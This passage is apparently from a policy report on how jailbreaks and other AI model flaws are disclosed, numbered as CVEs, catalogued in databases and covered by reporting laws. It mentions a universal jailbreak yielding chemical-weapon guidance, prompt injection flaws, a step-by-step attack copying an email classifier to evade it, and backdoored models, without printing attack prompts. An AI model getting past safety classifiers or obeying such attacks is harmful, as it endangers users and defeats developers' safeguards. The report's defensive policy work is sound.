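In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's address with evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's feedback buttons, which let users label an answer as unsafe but not explain the method behind it or track the complaint. Users also get no acknowledgement. Such reports may never reach the confirmation stage of the patching process.

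Reporting a flaw directly to the developer doesn't guarantee a fix. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release. In its experience, the developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports, but on conditions that many researchers dislike. Under a traditional embargo, the finder stays silent for a few months and can still warn other affected companies. The bounty agreements have no end date and don't clearly allow a researcher to tell Google about a jailbreak first submitted to OpenAI, even if it works on both companies' models. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation about its flaws, especially when it may not pay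 them.

Some testers seem to be staying away from bounty programmes. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, Hacker News commenters complained that participants had no recourse if the company rejected their submission, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report flaws. One wrote that the subject was well within their interests but the agreement was "a lot to ask". These comments don't show how many capable people refused to apply.

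There is a reasonable case for restricting entry. When Anthropic (2025) opened an earlier bounty, it said that inviting participants let it give timely feedback on submissions. Software maintainers who receive reports in bulk fix only a small share of them, and an open channel for jailbreaks would probably attract thousands of trivial reports, such as a chatbot swearing. These are reasons to sort reports quickly, but they don't justify requiring a researcher to stay silent about a flaw the company has already fixed. Short programmes are also a poor fit because a flaw could turn up at any time. Anthropic's earlier bounty closed to submissions on 18 May 2025, and its participants moved to another invitation-only programme four days later.

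### Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks

The cyber programme that Anthropic set up after the suspension of Fable 5 is much closer to the software procedure. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing anything, publish it on an agreed date, and report it to other companies whose models it affects. Reporting to other companies matters most when several models share a flaw. Anthropic rates the findings on its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale.

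Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and secretive about biological ones more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk. The timing fits, since the programme followed a government shutdown over a cyber jailbreak. There could also be a technical reason, which is that software companies can still patch the vulnerabilities a published cyber jailbreak helps attackers find, while there is no comparable way to protect people from a new pathogen. That would justify stricter rules about publishing biological prompts, but hardly a ban on telling another developer about them.

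The programme doesn't pay, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own reasoning. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the company has argued that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels is a risk because someone could sell a jailbreak on the black market instead.

### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers looking for jailbreaks have to ask a model for things its developer forbids. This generally breaks the usage policy, so the developer could close their accounts or, in principle, sue them. Software companies deal with this through a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that such a promise may not cover jailbreaks if the programme offering it puts jailbreaks out of scope.

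Even when a safe harbour applies, a company can waive only its own legal claims, so a promise from OpenAI doesn't protect a researcher who tries the same prompt on Gemini. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But that policy was written with computer security in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers getting a chatbot to produce dangerous text.

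Testers are more likely to lose their accounts than to be sued. Automated systems can't easily tell a tester from an attacker, because both send the same requests. Anthropic says the same of cybersecurity work in general, where legitimate and harmful activity differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A programme could therefore protect its testers by registering their accounts in advance, but people usually look for a programme only after they have found something.

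Possessing images of child sexual abuse is illegal in many places whatever the purpose, so a researcher who finds that a model produces them can't safely save them and attach them to a report, even if the company welcomes such reports.

### Why some companies resist

Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong way to address jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

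A developer can retrain a safety classifier within a day, as Sangfor did, but changing the model's own behavior can take months and still leave some attacks working. Google therefore has a good argument against promising a complete fix within 90 days. That is still a poor reason to refuse the report, because a company can't begin the quick mitigation or the long-term work until it knows about the flaw.

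Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from disclosing flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers who document their models' risks may be creating evidence for later negligence suits against them. They add that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI, but withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill.

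This shows that at least one company worries about liability, but it doesn't show that the worry explains any particular unanswered email. Ignoring reports would also be legally risky, because the researcher keeps a copy and an automated reply is some evidence that the company received the warning. A cautious lawyer might well prefer a record of a prompt response. Understaffed safety teams seem at least as likely an explanation for unanswered reports.

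### Proposals for a disclosure system

Researchers have been designing alternatives since 2024. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued that the software procedure should cover more than security. A biased hiring model, for example, may harm people without any attacker. Their framework has four main parts:

- **Extended model cards.** The developer publishes what the model is for and how it should behave, so there is something to compare a report against.
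- **A scope that can grow.** The programme starts accepting new kinds of report as people put the model to uses the developer didn't foresee.
- **An independent panel.** Outsiders settle disputes about whether a reported behaviour is really a flaw.
- **Automated verification.** Software checks whether the evidence supports the claim.

The panel would have been useful when DeepSeek objected to the CERT/CC report, since the two sides disagreed more about what to call the model's behavior than about what the model had done. Ghosh and others later tried these ideas with hundreds of testers at DEF CON, a large hacker convention.

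*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, focuses more on the relationship between researchers and companies. It calls for standard report forms and rules of conduct for testers, and for company programmes that accept reports of a broad range of flaws and offer a legal safe harbour. It also calls for shared infrastructure that sends each report to everyone it concerns.

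In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an attempt to build that infrastructure. Its developers worked with 49 experts from 32 organisations and consulted companies including Anthropic and Google. They surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, which differed widely in what they accepted, how they classified harm, how many questions they included, and whether they allowed anonymous reports. A report written for one system would often lack something another required.

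The FLARE-AI reporting form opens with a few questions that sort the report, so users don't have to decide whether the problem is a "vulnerability" or an "incident". It then shows only the relevant fields, up to 30 in all, of which six are required. It suggests recipients, such as developers, CERT/CC and public incident databases, and produces a machine-readable file for them. If users indicate that a report involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs them to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material itself.

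The system's delivery of reports is still mostly a demonstration. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, the system produced a file and a list of places to send it. That would save much of the day that Zhu and colleagues say a researcher spends on forms. But the system can't make a company answer, and sending a report to more recipients makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients independently had a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. For the most dangerous reports, it might be better to send the full prompts only to developers whose models are affected and a short description to everyone else.

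Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an organisation that does more than forward reports. For now, they ask each company to keep its programmes open all year, publish its criteria for severity, allow appeals to an independent expert, and let researchers notify governments and other developers. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would:

- accept jailbreaks from outsiders after checking who they are
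- grade every report against the same criteria, with help from specialists
- notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo
- pay the finder from a fund supported by the companies, and help them publish afterwards.

It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long each took to fix. The fix times would be particularly valuable because there is no public series for models comparable to the Zero Day Initiative's dates, which can be used to measure how quickly vendors fix software.

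A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would have to guard its files very carefully, because anyone who broke in would get working jailbreaks for all the leading models, some of them not yet fixed and others only partly fixed. CERT/CC has held sensitive reports since 1988, but most of those become harmless once people install the patches. The clearinghouse might have to protect some of its files for as long as the affected models, including downloaded copies, remain in use.

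## CVE identifiers, AI flaw databases and legal reporting duties

Software companies have shared a public register of vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, since 1999. The nonprofit MITRE manages it with funding from CISA. Each record has a serial number that a vendor, a scanning tool and a hospital's security team can all use to identify the same fault. Companies disagree about whether model flaws should get these numbers, and nobody yet runs the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreaks. Several specialised databases record AI failures in other ways, and new laws require developers to report some failures to regulators.

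### How a CVE record comes about

More than 530 organisations can issue identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). These CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) include software vendors, security researchers and national response teams. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, set out the procedure:

1. The finder contacts the CNA with the most suitable scope, which is often the vendor.
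2. The CNA decides whether the report describes a vulnerability.
3. It reserves an identifier, which can stay private during an embargo.
4. Once someone publishes the identifier and the vulnerability, the CNA publishes the record. It has 72 hours if it made the disclosure itself.
5. It updates the record when important facts change, for example when a fix becomes available.

A vendor can't keep a public vulnerability out of the CVE list by ignoring a request for a CVE number. If the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the vulnerability exists. If the body decides that it does, it tells another CNA to assign the number within a further 72 hours.

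The August revision also requires each CNA to offer a way of requesting identifiers without terms that would prevent publication. A CNA that doesn't do this loses its first claim to assign the identifier. An AI developer that is a CNA can still require confidentiality from people in its bounty programme, but it loses that claim if everyone who requests an identifier must agree to confidentiality.

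A CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the vulnerability and its type, and link to a public source. It should also list the fixed versions. These details make the record useful to people who never spoke to the finder.

CVE-2024-3303, for example, is a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. According to its record, reproduced in *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer security centre, CIRCL, the flaw let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue, which is a task or bug report. It affected versions from 16.0 onwards, and GitLab fixed it in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. An administrator running 17.7.2 can therefore tell, without knowing how the attack works, that the server is vulnerable and needs at least 17.7.4. A scanner can make the same comparison on thousands of servers, then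 repeat it later to check that the update is installed.

### What a model flaw does to the record

A record for a jailbreak would be much harder to use. A hosted chatbot can change while the version its users see stays the same, as when OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt. A new version may also make an attack rarer without stopping it, so "fixed in version 2" could be misleading. The CVE Program lets CNAs treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability. A developer that retrains a model three times, each time leaving some attacks working, could therefore end up with as few as one identifier or as many as four.

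The CVE rules are also unclear about how many identifiers to assign when one attack works on several companies' models. Products that share vulnerable code get one identifier, and others should get separate ones. The Inception jailbreak worked on eight chatbots, so it might need as many as eight identifiers. But another rule requires a single identifier when products rely on a shared function that cannot be used securely, which arguably describes how all language models read text.

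Scanners can rely on version numbers because vulnerable code stays vulnerable until someone changes it. To check a model's behaviour, a scanner might have to run the attack itself, perhaps hundreds of times if the attack rarely works. Few companies would want customers running jailbreaks against their service every night.

Model flaws can still be eligible for CVE identifiers. Under CVE rules, CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, and they must not refuse one solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If they can't decide whether to assign an identifier, they should assign one so that people can discuss the problem.

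Under the rules, however, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" generally isn't a vulnerability. This would probably exclude most jailbreaks of safety classifiers. An earlier version, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), made an exception for a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. Anthropic's statement that its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time might have come close to such a claim. The 2026 version replaces that example with narrower ones, such as a detection method that is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific vulnerability in its implementation.

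### The argument over numbering model flaws

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the most detailed case against assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in models. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and software for running models, argues that a model is a static file of numbers and that the vulnerabilities are in the programs that load and use it. It compares the model to a database that receives an attacker's commands through a website. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the website.

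NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE identifier. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? Would the identifier help users fix this particular model, rather than just restate that an attack works on models in general? NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. Its one exception is a model that someone has deliberately backdoored through poisoned training data, because the compromised weights are a specific file that people can track.

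The first question is less decisive than it looks, because a program with a buffer overflow also carries out its instructions exactly as written, and people still consider it faulty. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that answers one has failed to do what they intended. The database analogy is also imperfect. A website's programmer can reliably separate commands from data, but nobody has found a reliable way to do this for the text that a language model processes.

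NVIDIA's argument is stronger on the second question. A record stating only that a model can be jailbroken would be nearly useless, since every model can be. But individual jailbreaks differ between versions, as 0DIN's counts for successive Claude models show, and a customer could use that information to decide when to upgrade.

The CVE Program seems to lean towards NVIDIA's view. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe a draft playbook from the program's AI working group, which covers prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models.

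### What OpenAI will number

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. In a policy published that November, OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, and directs people to separate safety channels for these. It generally assigns identifiers to security vulnerabilities in software it distributes, such as an app that users have to update, but not to faults on its own servers.

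Not assigning a CVE identifier when customers have nothing to install is reasonable if the identifier's only purpose is to tell them what to install. But outsiders may then never learn that a serious fault in ChatGPT existed or how long it lasted. Microsoft, by contrast, gave EchoLeak a CVE identifier even though customers had nothing to install.

OpenAI's policy is explicit, but *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that only 64% of 264 AI vendors had any channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Many companies that build applications on third-party models had generic policies that didn't address AI.

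*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, records several participants' concern that AI vulnerabilities attract more attention than other kinds, which discourages disclosure. Where norms are weak, an organisation may avoid looking for flaws in its own systems. Giving every jailbreak its own identifier could make this worse if journalists then ranked companies by the number of jailbreaks listed, since the company that looked hardest would appear to have the worst model.

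### How far the precedents go

People who want identifiers for models can point to CVE-2019-20634, a record about the classifier in Proofpoint's email filter. As of September 2022, the workshop report identified no other CVE entry that discussed a vulnerability in a machine learning model. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the filter put its scores in email headers. An attacker could collect these scores to train a copy of the classifier, study the copy to learn what scored well, and write malicious emails that received better scores.

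The Proofpoint entry is a fairly weak precedent for giving CVE identifiers to models, because Proofpoint could probably have stopped the copying by removing the scores from the headers, without retraining anything. Its severity score, 3.7 out of 10, reflects only a small loss of confidentiality. On NVIDIA's account, the flaw is that an application reveals too much about its model. The Face ID entry that Spring and colleagues found is a stronger precedent, because Apple said it fixed the models themselves.

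The other precedent is a note CERT/CC published in March 2020 about classifiers trained by gradient descent. It notified no vendors and knew of no specific practical solution, but it recommended adversarial training and ordinary defences. It also warned that some other proposed defences stop working once the attacker knows about them.

The note shows that a security organisation can publish a useful warning about a flaw that has no vendor and no fix. But it contains nothing a scanner can check. The center last updated it in June 2020, so readers can't use it to find out whether any product has become safer since. Its severity field contains 0 instead of the 10.0 that Spring and colleagues calculated, because nobody filled in the underlying ratings.

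### The case for a separate system

In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues agree with much of NVIDIA's diagnosis but disagree about what to do. They accept that virtually every model has potential vulnerabilities, so a list of them would add little. Instead, they want companies to report which vulnerabilities attackers are exploiting, and how. They say that adapting existing cybersecurity or AI reporting to this task is "doomed to fail".

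Several of their reasons concern evidence. A researcher can usually share the vulnerable part of a program, but a company may refuse to share its model or training data because they are trade secrets. It may also be impossible to prove whether bad data, reused weights or faulty code caused a behaviour. And a flaw can matter in one product but not another. A vision system that confuses red with green is dangerous in a car but only annoying at a supermarket checkout.

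Bieringer and colleagues propose reproducing the underlying problem on a public model when the original model is secret. For example, if a certain string makes a private chatbot repeat its training data, the company could demonstrate the same effect on an open model, and other developers could then test their own models. The researchers acknowledge that this works only if the company has correctly identified the cause.

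They also suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, giving developers shared material for the next round of training. Batches suit the way developers repair models, but they would also be valuable to attackers, so developers should get them first.

*Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead recommends extending the CVE system because companies already use it. CVE rules allow an identifier for a product that someone has modified to make it malicious, so the paper is only partly right that the system excludes backdoored models and poisoned datasets. A legitimate model with tampered weights could qualify, but one that an attacker built and uploaded as a trap probably wouldn't, because it was malicious from the start.

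The CVE Program's rules sensibly recommend an identifier when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. A backdoor in a downloadable model meets that test because everyone who has a copy should replace it. A prompt injection flaw in an agent also meets it if customers can disconnect the agent from their email.

Giving a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot a public identifier would mainly help hold the company accountable. If the jailbreaks that Kuszmar reported to Anthropic had been given public identifiers, anyone could have recorded that they worked again after the company marked them resolved. Each entry would need test dates and success rates, which CVE records aren't designed to hold.

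The number of records is a weaker objection. If 20 models each had 130 jailbreaks with no overlap, they would produce 2,600 records, about 3% of the number published in the first ten months of 2026. The work of testing and updating those records would be a bigger problem.

### The 2026 pilot for AI laboratories

In August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary status as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) under a pilot. The pilot covers vulnerabilities that their models find in other organisations' software, not flaws in the models themselves.

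AI bug-finding has surged. In April, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who oversees vulnerability coordination at CISA, said AI companies should have a bigger role in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Letting them issue CVE numbers moves some of the work to the companies producing the bug reports.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lasts six months, after which the programme will review it. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have people validate each finding, and propose a fix where feasible. They must also defer to whoever is responsible for the software:

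| Where the laboratory's model finds the bug | Who assigns the identifier |
|---|---|
| A product whose vendor is a CNA | The vendor, never the laboratory |
| A product whose security policy names another CNA | That CNA, unless its terms make this impossible |
| A product with neither | The laboratory, if nobody else has done so within 72 hours |

The pilot document adds to the confusion by saying that the research should focus on "frontier labs' products and applications" with meaningful adoption. But under the first row of the table, a laboratory could not use the pilot for any vendor that is already a CNA, which includes OpenAI. OpenAI's separate policy for its own products still excludes jailbreaks.

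### Four places to look up an AI failure

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a US nonprofit, is the closest thing to a CVE list for AI. Its records are either reports, which document a single occurrence with evidence, or vulnerabilities, which describe failures that recur. AVID now focuses on general-purpose AI, including agents and complete applications, and treats its records from before 2025 as legacy entries.

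The AI Incident Database collects failures of deployed systems, mostly from news reports. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI, with case studies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers incidents and hazards from the news and uses AI to summarise them.

| Database | One record is | Entries in June 2025 | How it stays current | Records a fix date? |
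|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | A single occurrence or a recurring failure | 53 | Plans a release every one to two weeks | No |
| AI Incident Database | A harmful event, with reports about it | Over 1,000 | Editors add events as reports arrive | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack technique or a case study | 31 case studies | MITRE issues periodic updates | No |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard in the news | Over 4,500 | Software processes news continually | No |

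The database sizes come from Bieringer and colleagues and are probably well out of date, especially for AVID, whose team has since rebuilt it. They are also hard to compare, because one entry can cover many events. For example, a single entry in the OECD monitor, *AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerabilities Leads to Cybersecurity Breaches in 2026* (2026), covers a year's increase in vulnerability discovery and breaches at several organisations.

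None of the four has a standard field for the date of a fix, so none can show how long fixes take. News-based databases are particularly unsuited to this because journalists usually write about a failure when it happens and may never report the repair. Draft standards for AI incident reports may not help much. Bieringer and colleagues note that the OECD scheme they are based on has 29 fields on matters such as who suffered harm, but none on attackers or their ability to exploit weaknesses.

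AVID says that, unlike the AI Incident Database, it stores reproducible details for specific models and datasets. But Bieringer and colleagues' comparison doesn't mark either database as containing reproducible incidents.

CVE records aren't ideal for measuring repair times, since the rules recommend listing fixed versions but don't require a date. Researchers can often look up when a vendor released a version, but not when it made an unannounced change to a chatbot's classifier.

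### One flaw, several records

The Proofpoint flaw shows how differently these systems describe the same problem:

| Source | Entry | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list | CVE-2019-20634 | A description and severity score, with "n/a" for vendor, product and version |
| US National Vulnerability Database | The same number | A weakness category, "Incorrect Comparison", and links to the vendor's advisories |
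| MITRE ATLAS | AML.CS0008 | A case study of the attack |
| AVID | AVID-2023-V009 | A classification as an adversarial example that arises in deployment |
| AI Incident Database | Outside its usual scope | It concentrates on harm from deployed systems |
| OECD monitor | Outside its usual scope | It relies on news of incidents and hazards |

The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) has to put a flaw that lets someone copy a classifier under "Incorrect Comparison", a category meant for ordinary code. An engineer would learn almost nothing about the flaw from that label. AVID's label is more informative, but its entry links back to the CVE record and adds no repair date.

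INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the affected version as anything up to and including 8 September 2019. A date is a sensible substitute for a version number when a vendor updates its classifier continuously. But the record doesn't name a version that fixes the flaw, so a customer can't tell whether the classifier in use the next day was any harder to copy.

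Finding similar records is laborious. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into attacks on AI, problems in the AI supply chain, and vulnerabilities unrelated to AI. If CNAs labelled flaws in model behaviour consistently, this sorting wouldn't be necessary. A reporting tool such as FLARE-AI can send one report to several databases, but each would still store it differently.

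### What the law requires

Companies submit to these databases voluntarily. The law requires some reports, but most reporting duties begin after a serious incident, not when a researcher finds a flaw.

| Law | Applies from | What starts the clock | Deadline for the first report | Flaw or incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A frontier developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Mostly incidents |
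| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A critical safety incident at a large frontier developer | 72 hours | Mostly incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Incidents |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | August 2025, for companies that sign | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Incidents |
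| EU AI Act, Article 73 | December 2027 at the earliest | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Incidents |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | September 2026 | The manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, or that a severe security incident has occurred | 24 hours, then a fuller report within 72 hours | Both |

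California's definition of a critical safety incident includes deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model. It also includes one kind of flaw even if no one is hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's amended law closely follows California's but has a much shorter reporting deadline.

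An ordinary jailbreak report would trigger none of the AI-specific duties. On the public evidence, even Amazon's finding about Fable 5 wouldn't have been a critical safety incident in California, because nobody had suffered harm and the model hadn't deceived its developer. Bieringer and colleagues similarly criticize the EU AI Act for defining reportable incidents by their harm rather than by the security failure that caused them. The code of practice goes slightly further by saying that a developer's report on a serious incident should include related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses.

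The Cyber Resilience Act is the only law in the table that is mainly about flaws. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a digital product that a cyber threat can exploit, which could include a model's learned behaviour. The Act covers software and devices sold in the EU and the remote services they need to work. A phone assistant that depends on its maker's servers is therefore probably covered, but a chatbot available only through a website generally isn't. Cars and medical devices that fall under their own EU safety rules are exempt.

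Even under this Act, the reporting period starts only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability, so a private report from a researcher alone doesn't start it.

None of these laws sets a fixed number of days for a developer to repair a flaw after learning of it. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities "without delay". If a high-risk system breaks the AI Act's rules, its provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it "immediately". The nearest thing to a deadline is in Article 79, which lets an authority order corrective action within at most 15 working days if it finds that an AI system presents a risk and doesn't comply with the Act. But that period begins with the order, which may come long after the first report, and the company can comply by withdrawing the system.

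Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must send a final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available. If no such measure is ever found, the final report is never due. Suppose a company learns on day 0 that attackers are using prompt injection against its assistant. It must send a warning by day 1 and more details by day 3. If it installs a filter on day 5, the final report is due by day 19, even if retraining the model takes until day 90.
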